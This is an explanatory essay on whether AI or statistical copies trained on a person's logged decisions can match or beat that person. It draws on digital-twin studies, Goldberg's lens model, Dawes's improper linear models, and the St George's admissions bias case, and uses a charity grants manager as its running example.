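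Besides this lack of individuality and the stereotyping, Peng and colleagues describe three other distortions. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned toward certain views, such as accepting hiring algorithms more readily than their humans did. And they were too rational and too well informed, often giving correct answers where their humans made mistakes. The exception was a famous published experiment, in which the twins strongly preferred the default option. They showed no such preference in a new experiment designed to test the same thing, so they had probably learned the famous result from their training text.

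The unequal accuracy may be fixable. When models were given interviews and survey answers, their accuracy on the General Social Survey varied by education and income no more than participants' own consistency did, but the excess rationality remained.

### Richer records, more training and newer models

Defenders of digital twins reply that the weak results come from poor records, poor training or old models. Park and colleagues have the best evidence that richer records help, since adding interviews and survey answers raised accuracy by 12 points over demographics alone. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also found that more data helped, though with diminishing returns. They built twins of 500 people from a German panel survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best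 accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the best average correlation was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found. Giving the model a person's past answers worked better than giving it a written summary of the person.

Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of question asked. A panel survey asks many related questions, so a twin can often draw on the person's answer to a similar one. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and evidence for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues instead asked about new situations. In Twin-2K-500, the language model also recovered far more of the individual signal on ten policy questions than on the others, as expected if the record contains a person's politics but not their reaction to an unfamiliar puzzle.

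Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a smaller study that tested the two kinds of question separately. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as health care and public surveillance. The best models inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6 percent accuracy, but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6 percent. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85.7 percent of the time. Access to an interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8 to 63.1 percent. Longer interviews did not reliably help, and one model got worse as they went on. When people changed their minds about health care, GPT-4o usually predicted the direction correctly (88.9 percent), but it was poor at predicting whether they would change their minds at all (49.4 percent).

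Better training helps mainly on questions like those in the training data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' records and answers to the target questions, and it matched 75.2 percent of answers, the best result in their study. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social-science studies. It explained 7.57 percent of individual deviations in those studies but only 0.73 percent in 40 studies it had not seen. On the unseen studies, an ordinary model without the extra training explained 1.77 percent, and a model trained with a second method explained 1.83 percent. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, fine-tuning on Twin-2K-500 answers lowered the share explained.

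The evidence on newer models is mixed. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier version of the work by Park and colleagues, in which twins reached 83 percent of retest accuracy with interviews and 86 percent with survey answers added. In the revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 87 and 92 percent. The revision may have changed other things too, but at least some of the gain probably comes from the model. Peng and colleagues found no improvement when they tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. Models from late 2026 may do better on the same outcomes, which anyone can check because the data are public.

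### From survey answers to logged decisions

Survey answers are an imperfect stand-in for decisions like the manager's, because answering costs nothing, whereas awarding a grant spends money and affects people. Park and colleagues' economic games come closest to her situation, since participants played for real money. In those games, the richer records did not improve predictions. Models given a participant's interview and survey answers missed that person's choice by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everyone missed by 0.28, and participants' repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. People's accounts of themselves seem to be a poor guide to how they divide money.

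Unlike the interviews, a decision log contains the person's own past decisions of the same kind. An earlier answer recovered 58 percent, against the language model's 10 percent, which suggests how valuable such evidence can be. But no new request is identical to an old one, so a copy of the manager will probably do best on routine requests with close precedents and worst on unusual ones, where it has to fall back on a general picture of her. Even many close precedents don't guarantee that a model will capture much of what is distinctive about a person. With 40,000 games of logged moves, the chess models were only about five points more accurate than a model of typical players.

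Unlike an ordinary log, a survey also records many people's answers to the same question, so researchers can subtract the average answer. The charity has only the manager's decision on each request. Surveys can also repeat a question to check how consistently a person answers. The charity's log contains no repeats, so the charity doesn't know how consistent the manager is.

The charity could estimate how often she repeats her own decisions by giving her 100 old requests again, with names and dates changed. The result would be approximate, because she would know that no money was at stake and might recognize some of the requests. Suppose she repeats her earlier decision on 82. Ignoring sampling error, which is about seven or eight points either way, the best possible copy would agree with her on somewhere between 82 and 90 percent of requests. A copy that agrees on 83 percent could then be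 close to the best possible or seven points below it. To narrow that range, the charity would have to show her some of the same requests several more times and see which ones she keeps changing her mind about.

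## Can a copy judge better than the person it was made from?

A copy can predict outcomes better than the person it was made from, up to a point, because it applies the person's usual rule to every case and doesn't get tired. Psychologists call this *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical method of bootstrapping by resampling data. The copy learns only from the person's own judgments and needs no information about outcomes to gain this advantage.

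Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention center whose ratings of callers correlate at 0.40 with what the callers go on to do. He asked whether anyone could raise that correlation to 0.50 without collecting data on outcomes. Here too, noise multiplies validity by √r, where r is the reliability of the ratings, so the same ratings without noise would have a validity of 0.40/√r. This is 0.50 if r is 0.64, which is about the reliability of survey answers. The psychologist could get the same improvement by rating every caller many times, afresh each time, and averaging the results, but using a model of him takes less work.

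### The lens model

A rule fitted to someone's judgments captures only part of what the person does, so a copy may leave out knowledge as well as noise. The *lens model*, which began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the benefit of removing noise from the harm of losing knowledge. In this model, a person sees an outcome only through cues, as through a lens. Suppose the charity later rates how well each funded project went. One regression predicts this rating from the cues (amount, reports on time, late reports). A second regression, the one used in policy capturing, predicts the manager's score out of 100 from the same cues. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model to check whether language models weight cues as an organization does.

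The two regressions are related by the lens model equation:

validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues. Rs is the correlation between the judge's scores and the best linear prediction of them, so it measures how closely her scores follow her own linear rule. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and equals 1 if her rule matches the best linear rule. C is the correlation between the two residuals, the parts of the outcome and of her score that the regressions don't predict.

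The equation follows from splitting the outcome and the score each into a part predicted from the cues and a residual. If the outcome and the score are scaled to have a variance of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Regression residuals don't correlate with the cues, so neither residual correlates with either predicted part. The correlation between outcome and score is therefore the covariance of the predicted parts, which is the first term, plus the covariance of the residuals, which is the second.

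If the regression replaces the judge, her residual disappears and Rs becomes 1. The model's validity is G × Re, and its gain over the judge is

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The model outperforms the judge when the first term is larger. If C is zero, the model outperforms any judge whose rule has some validity but who doesn't follow that rule perfectly.

A positive C means that the judge's departures from her rule were partly right. The manager might mark a request down because she has heard that the applicant's treasurer resigned. The log doesn't store that fact, so no model could learn this from the log. Or she might worry about late reports only when the amount is large. A simple linear rule can't express that habit, but a neural network could learn it from the log. A more flexible copy can therefore keep some of the knowledge that a linear one loses.

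### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on data that Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. Each of the 861 patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient's profile of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a regression model to predict each psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. He did the same for the average of all 29 ratings.

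| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical clinician, the first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241 and the second is about 0.045. Their sum, 0.286, matches the reported 0.28 apart from rounding. The model's validity is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313. C would have to be about 0.13 for the clinician to match the model.

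The model beat its own clinician in 86 percent of cases, and no clinician beat their model by more than 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still beat their clinicians. The typical model scored 0.07 below its clinician at the worst site and 0.10 above at the best.

The average gain is real but small. As a rough translation, if half the patients are psychotic and a judge calls half of them psychotic, a correlation of v means the judge is right (1 + v)/2 of the time. The clinician would be right about 64 percent of the time and the model 65.5 percent.

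### The size of the gain in other tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model figures for 259 tasks. Models of the judges had a mean validity of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. However, most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and the 0.64 was calculated (as G × Re) from the same cases used to fit the models. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test a model.

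The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were predictable and judges were inconsistent. It was smaller when judges had experience or had to find the cues themselves instead of being given them. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so the experts apparently knew things that the regressions didn't capture.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and excludes studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 52 tasks, the models' mean gain in accuracy over the judges was 0.07, and the models were more accurate in 42 of the tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts includes zero (−0.07 to 0.10).

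The evidence that models gain less over experts than over novices is weak, so the manager's expertise is not a strong reason for the charity to plan with 0.03. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in 44 of the tasks, the order reversed, with gains of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. The two groups had also mostly done different tasks. The novices included students guessing runners' marathon times, where the gains were large, while the experts included analysts forecasting the returns on securities. Only one study, on weather forecasting, gave experts and novices the same tasks, and its models gained nothing in any of the four.

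A model can also be less accurate than the person it imitates because of how it was built. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers judged 74 percent of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments got 72 percent right. But many of the financial ratios used as cues had very lopsided distributions. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than their officers.

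### The judge's weights and other weights

Bootstrapping suggests that people have good rules and follow them badly, but Dawes pointed out that this needs a further test. If the model is good because of the judge's weights, those weights should beat random ones. For each of five data sets, he and Corrigan built 10,000 rules with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. They also tried giving every cue equal weight. The table shows the validity of each method.

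| What was predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
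| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the model of the judge in all five comparisons, and random weights beat it in three. This happens because rules that agree on the direction of each cue tend to give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Much of the gain from bootstrapping therefore comes from adding up sensible cues consistently, and relatively little comes from the judge's particular weights.

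The judge still has to know which cues are sensible. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted particular features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features did once a regression had weighted them against survival. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, which includes this study, a model that imitated the doctors' overall ratings did no better than the ratings themselves (a difference of −0.01).

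If the charity only wants its grants to succeed, it may not need the manager's 1,000 decisions. It could ask her which facts matter and whether each counts for or against an applicant, then put them on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. If it wants a system that decides as she does, it needs her weights even if they don't predict success any better, because they determine which applicants near the cut-off get the money. Equal weighting also requires a short list of relevant facts, and nobody has one for a chess position or a ten-page proposal.

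### Picking the likeliest decision

Machine-learning researchers have found similar gains with more flexible models. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that a model trained to predict judges' bail decisions does better at reducing crime than the judges do. The result comes from a simulation, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The model also learned from multiple judges, so part of the gain may come from averaging across them. Averaging would not correct errors that judges make consistently, and the review cites an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

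Chess is a cleaner test because anyone can measure how well a copy plays. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next move in Lichess games, without telling them which moves were good. The networks learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Zhang and colleagues then varied a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move as often as its predicted probability implies, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. Near 0, the first two networks both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated. The third did not surpass its players.

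A model at temperature 1 reproduces the average of the people it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this average cannot do better than the best of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor its most likely move, which works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move often gets the most votes. For the first network, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a blunder would have done the most harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy one rated 2000. In line with this, the moves in the third network's games varied less.

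These networks copied groups of people, but Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single person it copies. If someone usually chooses the best option and otherwise picks at random from all the options, the best option is always their most likely choice. A model that always picks the most likely choice will therefore outperform them.

Real mistakes are less evenly spread across requests. For yes-or-no decisions, a perfect copy that always picks the manager's likelier answer will be right on every request where she is more likely to be right than wrong, and wrong on every request where she is more likely to be wrong. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of being right on 875 of 1,000 requests and a 10 percent chance on the other 125. She will be right about 800 times, and the copy 875 times. But the copy will be wrong on all of the other 125, including the dozen or so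 that she would have got right.

The copy can even do worse than she does. If she has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 700 requests and a 30 percent chance on each of the other 300, she will be right about 720 times and the copy only 700.

### One judge or many

Removing the noise from a person's judgments makes them as good as that person's own rule applied consistently, but no better. Pooling several people's judgments can do better, because it also removes errors that they don't share.

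Suppose the error in a grants officer's score has three independent parts. The first is shared by all officers and has variance S. The second is stable and specific to this officer, with variance P. The third is random noise, with variance N. The final column gives the typical error, as a standard deviation, when S = 100, P = 100 and N = 200.

| Source of the score | Error variance | Typical error |
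|---|---|---|
| One officer | S + P + N | 20.0 points |
| Perfect copy of one officer | S + P | 14.1 points |
| Average of four officers | S + (P + N)/4 | 13.2 points |
| Average of perfect copies of four officers | S + P/4 | 11.2 points |

With these numbers, the average of three officers would be exactly as accurate as a perfect copy of one. Averaging any number of officers or copies could not bring the typical error below 10 points, because averaging does not remove the error they share. Cronbach and Gleser wrote in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception, a model of their judgments will have it too.

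Goldberg's clinicians show the same pattern. Their averaged ratings had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical clinician's model and 0.33 for a model of the average. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so a model could remove little more but could still lose some valid knowledge. The average also had a higher G than the typical clinician (0.72 against 0.68). Greater consistency alone can't raise G, so some of the clinicians' odd weightings must have canceled out. Averaging requires every clinician to rate every case, so Goldberg suggested using a model of the group's average instead, which would lose little accuracy.

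A single judge could be much better or worse than the group. The best of the 29 models reached 0.43, close to the 0.46 of the best possible linear rule, and the worst reached 0.16. Nobody could have reliably picked out the best model without the diagnoses, because how closely clinicians followed a linear rule was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of clinicians who resembled the group performed about as well as the group, while models of less typical clinicians were much better or much worse, so a charity that copies one unusual manager takes a similar risk.

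Having many sources also helps in ways that a log from one person cannot. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. Taking a vote among experts can fail when they share misconceptions, but the model still did well if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. In a third experiment, the model combined facts from different experts to answer 34 percent of questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20 percent for a simple baseline.

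Shrinkage pulls a copy's judgments toward other people's, which removes some of the manager's peculiar errors along with some of her peculiar insights. The copy may therefore judge better than she does, but part of the improvement would come from other people's judgment.

Asking the same source repeatedly can't replace asking a second one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three AI models 150 competition mathematics questions and took a majority vote over 16 answers. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16, and further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Having a model write and run a program corrected more errors than it introduced. The charity's nearest equivalent to running a program is checking how the grants turned out. The log doesn't record those outcomes, and the charity can learn them only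 for requests the manager approved.

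## Which biases and inconsistencies pass into the copy?

A copy loses most of a person's random errors and keeps the systematic ones. Random errors point in different directions and cancel out over many cases, so a copy can judge better than the person it imitates. A systematic error looks like part of the person's rule because it always points the same way, and more data makes the copy reproduce it more exactly.

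### A penalty of five points

Suppose the manager takes 5 points off the score of every first-time applicant without meaning to, and her scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 8 points. Half the requests come from first-time applicants, who otherwise resemble the rest. The copy can then estimate the penalty from the difference between the two groups' average scores. After n decisions each average rests on n/2 scores and has an error variance of 64/(n/2), or 128/n, so the standard error of the difference is

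√(128/n + 128/n) = 16/√n

| Decisions in the log | Standard error | Likely range of the estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 points | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 points | 4.7 to 5.3 |

A copy trained on 100 of her decisions might treat first-time applicants much better or much worse than she does, but one trained on 10,000 will take off almost exactly 5 points, as she does. Adding more of her own decisions won't reduce this penalty, because all her scores for first-time applicants include it.

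For some applicants the copy is harsher than the manager. Take a first-time applicant whose request deserves 38 points when the cut-off is 35. The manager's score will average 33, but her random variation will lift it to 35 or more about 40 percent of the time. The copy gives 33 every time and always refuses. (First-time applicants who deserve more than 40 gain, because the copy never refuses them on a bad day.)

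Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning about misconceptions that several judges share. A copy of one manager also keeps her individual quirks, because it includes no other judges' decisions to dilute them.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, automated a bias of this kind more than forty years ago. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of deciding which applicants to interview, and the school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen wrote the program after a careful analysis of how staff made their choices. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

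The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and members of racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected existing bias.

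Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes how the practice came to light. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. In November 1986 Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection.

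Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. By the time of the editorial, the school had offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

The program copied a panel, so it probably lost some of the individual selectors' quirks. The prejudice survived because, by Collier's account of his colleagues, enough of the selectors had it. A program that copied a single prejudiced selector could have been more or less prejudiced than this one, depending on the selector.

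The close match with the panel should not have reassured anyone. A fair program that chose those 60 applicants for interview in place of 60 others would have differed from the real one on 120 of 2,000 decisions, and so agreed with it 94 percent of the time. You can't tell from a single agreement figure whether the disagreements are scattered errors or all concern people with foreign names.

### Deleting the sensitive field

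Leaving race off the application form did not prevent discrimination at St George's, because surnames and birthplaces hinted at it. Deleting a field from a log often fails for a similar reason. The copy still has to predict decisions that depended on the missing fact, and it will use any remaining field that carries the same information. If the manager takes 5 points off first-time applicants and the charity deletes that field, the best prediction of her score takes off

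5 × P(first-time | remaining fields)

In her log, a group with no reports, either on time or late, has almost certainly never had a grant. Deleting the words "no earlier grants" but keeping the report counts would therefore leave the penalty close to 5 points.

Suppose the charity also deletes the reports, leaving only the amount requested as a clue to whether an applicant is new. If 80 percent of first-time applicants ask for less than £5,000, compared with 30 percent of established groups, a small request has a 73 percent chance of coming from a first-time applicant and a large one 22 percent. The copy therefore takes 3.6 points off small requests and 1.1 off large ones, and the average gap between the two groups falls from 5 points to 1.3. But an established group that asks for a small amount now loses 3.6 points because it resembles a first-time applicant, a penalty the manager never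 applied to anyone.

A proxy for a sensitive field can predict decisions better than the field itself. The Independent reported that later research from St Mary's, another London school, found that a European surname predicted getting a place more strongly than ethnic origin did. That would make sense if selectors were reacting to the names. Deleting ethnic origin from such a log but keeping surnames would remove very little of the bias.

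Clues that could bias a judgment are even harder to remove from free text. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a person's name changed the quality of a model's advice, and tests whether writing style alone can bias a model's grading. A copy that reads whole grant applications will encounter hundreds of such clues, and nobody could remove them all without also removing the text it needs to judge.

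It can work better to train the model with the sensitive field, so that it attributes the penalty to that field, and then enter the same value for every applicant when using the copy. If the rule is a simple sum, this removes the 5 points without distorting the weights on amount and reports. A neural network may still spread part of the penalty over related fields, so the charity would have to check the result. It would also have to decide whether the penalty is a bias or something the manager wants, which it can't tell from her scores alone.

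### The influence of the previous case

People's decisions also depend on things unrelated to the case, such as their previous decision. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied US asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires, and found that a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely. The asylum data cover about 150,000 decisions by 357 judges, who take randomly assigned cases in order of arrival. The loan officers reviewed old loan files in random order for an experiment. The umpires called each pitch a strike or a ball, and cameras recorded exactly where it went.

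| Decision-makers | Fall in the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 0.5 points | 3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, leaving out judges who nearly always grant or refuse |
| Loan officers on flat pay | 8 points | 23 points for officers who approve 30 to 70 percent of loans |
| Umpires calling strikes | 0.9 points | 3.5 points for consecutive pitches near the edge of the strike zone |

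The 3.5-point figure comes from slides by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), where the effect was only 0.2 points when the right call was obvious. Across all the loan officers, the effect almost disappeared when pay depended on accuracy.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the gambler's fallacy is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks poor after a strong one. In the gambler's fallacy, people expect good and bad cases to alternate more often than they would by chance, so they expect a weaker case after a good one. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski report that candidates got lower assessments when the same evaluator's other candidates were better, and that the previous candidate mattered most. Their 2021 version used about 29,000 interviews for study grants, a task fairly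 close to the manager's work.

An item's position in the sequence also affects its score. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored five items, with two people assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. Early scores bunched together, apparently because people were leaving room for more extreme items later. The two weakest items therefore scored higher when they came early, and the best item scored higher when it came late.

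It is possible to work out how many decisions such an effect changes. Let a be the overall approval rate and b the gap between the approval rates after a refusal and after an approval. For the overall rate to stay at a, the rate after an approval must be a − b(1 − a), and the rate after a refusal must be a + ba. Approvals precede a share a of decisions and refusals a share 1 − a, so the share of decisions that change is

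a × b(1 − a) + (1 − a) × ba = 2ab(1 − a)

With the manager's approval rate of 60 percent and a gap of 8 points, this comes to 3.8 percent, or 38 of her 1,000 decisions.

A copy that sees only the facts of each request will lose most of this effect. Whether a request follows an approval is unrelated to its merits, so the copy learns her average response. The log stores dates but not the order of requests within a day, and here that omission helps the charity because it makes the effect harder to learn.

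A copy that sees the previous decision will learn how it affects the next one and may exaggerate the effect. Suppose the manager approves 45 percent of borderline requests after an approval and 55 percent after a refusal. A copy that always picks the more likely decision will refuse every borderline request that follows an approval and approve every one that follows a refusal, so it will alternate through a run of borderline requests. It will still agree with her on 55 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent if it couldn't see the previous decision. The worse design would therefore score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. A developer can make this mistake without noticing, for example by listing the manager's latest decisions in order in a language model's prompt.

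The manager's budget gives her one good reason to let earlier decisions affect later ones. The asylum judges had no quotas, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue checked whether the judges were setting their own. If a judge were following a quota, the next decision should depend on how many cases the judge had recently granted, not on the order of those grants. The researchers held the number of recent grants constant and found that the latest decision still affected the next one. The charity could run the same check by holding constant the amount of money already spent.

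### Standards that drift

A person's rule can also change slowly over the years. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) examined decisions to accept or turn down donor livers for transplant patients. MELD, a single score for how sick a patient is, came into use in the United States in 2002. It dominated the decisions at first, but its estimated weight fell over the following years as clinicians grew reluctant to rely on one number.

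Chan and colleagues built a model whose weights could change after each decision and its outcome. It ranked an offer the clinicians accepted above one they refused 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for a neural network trained by ordinary behavioral cloning. The advantage is modest, though the changing model used only a simple weighted sum at any given moment. The data describe treatment centers, not individual doctors, so some of the drift in the weights may come from staff changes. The method also assumes that the log contains everything the decision-maker saw, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this.

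Suppose the manager took off 4 points for each late report in 2022, 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A copy fitted to all four years without the dates will take off about 10 points, a penalty she never used and well below her current 16.

Adding the date helps only if the model's weight on late reports can change with it. If the date can only raise or lower all scores together, the copy will learn that she has become stricter in general, and will mark down groups that have never been late. If the weight can change, the model may learn that she takes off 4 more points each year, and so take off 20 in 2026 even if she settled on 16.

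The charity could instead train only on her decisions from 2025. That leaves 250 decisions, a quarter of the log, which doubles the standard error of every estimate. It also assumes that her latest standard is her best. She may have become stricter because she learned that late reports are a sign of trouble, or because four years of chasing them wore her out. If she was worn out, her earlier decisions would be closer to her considered judgment.

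### Two moods averaged into one rule

Goldberg wrote that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions affect his judgment. He treated the resulting variation as random error, which a fitted rule removes. That works if a bad day only moves all the scores up or down, but if the manager's mood changes which facts she considers, averaging can produce a rule she has never followed.

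In this example, she judges requests mainly by purpose in quiet weeks and mainly by price in rushed weeks. Each kind of request is split evenly between quiet and rushed weeks. The table shows how often she approves each kind.

| Request | Quiet weeks | Rushed weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, with a strong purpose | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Cheap, with a weak purpose | 20% | 90% | 55% |

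If the two kinds are equally common, she approves 55 percent of these requests in either mood. A copy that has no information about how busy she was, and picks the likelier decision, will approve all of them. It therefore approves a larger share than she ever does, and it matches her decision on only 55 percent of them.

The same thing happens with amounts. If she would grant the full £9,000 for a freezer in a quiet week and nothing in a rushed one, a model trained to minimize squared error will propose £4,500, which is not enough to buy the freezer.

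With a field for workload, the copy can learn both rules, and its agreement on these requests rises to 85 percent. The charity can then enter "quiet week" for every request, which it can't do with the manager herself. That is about as close as a cloned model can get to her considered judgment, provided her quiet-week decisions are better and the log contains enough of them. Her log has no workload field, but the charity could make a rough one by counting the requests she decided each week.

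### What an audit can find

Collier's test at St George's, which changed one fact and compared the scores, is easier to run on a copy than on a person, who might remember the first version or guess the purpose. The charity could run all 1,000 old requests through the copy twice, once with the applicants marked as first-time and once as established. It would have to change related fields together, because a first-time applicant can't have four on-time reports. Similarly, changing a surname but not the birthplace may reveal only part of a bias. If the copy runs on a language model, the charity should repeat the test after every update. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* cites comparisons of student selection in which the size and even the direction of bias differed between versions of a model.

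An auditor also needs the sensitive field that a developer may want to delete. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the medical school application form, because the share of minority students at a school means little without their share of the applicants. St George's had looked good compared with Westminster Medical School, because 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster.

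Sequence effects and drift can be detected in a large enough log. With 600 approvals and 400 refusals, the difference between the manager's approval rate after an approval and after a refusal has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. An effect of 8 points, as with the loan officers on flat pay, would probably show, but one of 3.3 points, as with the asylum judges, would be indistinguishable from chance. To look for drift, the charity could fit the rule separately to each year and compare the weights, with the same loss of precision as before.

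These tests don't show which decisions were wrong. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue could estimate that about 1.6 percent of asylum decisions in their most affected group would have gone the other way without the sequence effect, but they could not tell which ones. They could identify the umpires' wrong calls because cameras provided an outside standard. The standard for the loans was weaker because it relied partly on the judgment of earlier bankers. A file counted as bad if the borrower had defaulted or if the bank had originally rejected the application.

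The order of cases should rarely matter, so finding that it influenced decisions is evidence of error. The 5-point penalty may be justified, because first-time applicants might really be riskier. Other grants officers could tell the charity whether the penalty is unusual, but they might share the same mistake. Results from funded projects would be better evidence. If first-time groups that scored 36 after the penalty did better than established groups that scored 36, the manager's penalty was probably too large, and her copy applies the same penalty.

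## How does the way decisions were recorded change what is learned?

A copy can pick up faults that the manager doesn't have, because it learns from the record of her decisions, which can misrepresent them. The *logging regime* is everything that determines which cases, information and decisions are logged, and the conditions under which she decides. If the regime changes, the copy can change too, even if the manager decides exactly as before.

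### Which cases reach the log

Suppose the manager decides 1,000 requests. To save typing, an assistant logs every request above £5,000 but only one in ten of the smaller ones, picked at random.

| Requests | Decided | Approved | Logged | Approvals in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 420 (70%) | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Large | 400 | 180 (45%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 460 | 222 (48%) |

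The overall approval rate in the log is wrong, but the rate for each request size is right. Behavioral cloning estimates the probability of a decision given the case, and selecting cases by a recorded field doesn't change that probability for the kinds of cases that remain. The estimate does become less precise, with the standard error of the approval rate for small requests rising from 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points when the log has 60 of them instead of 600.

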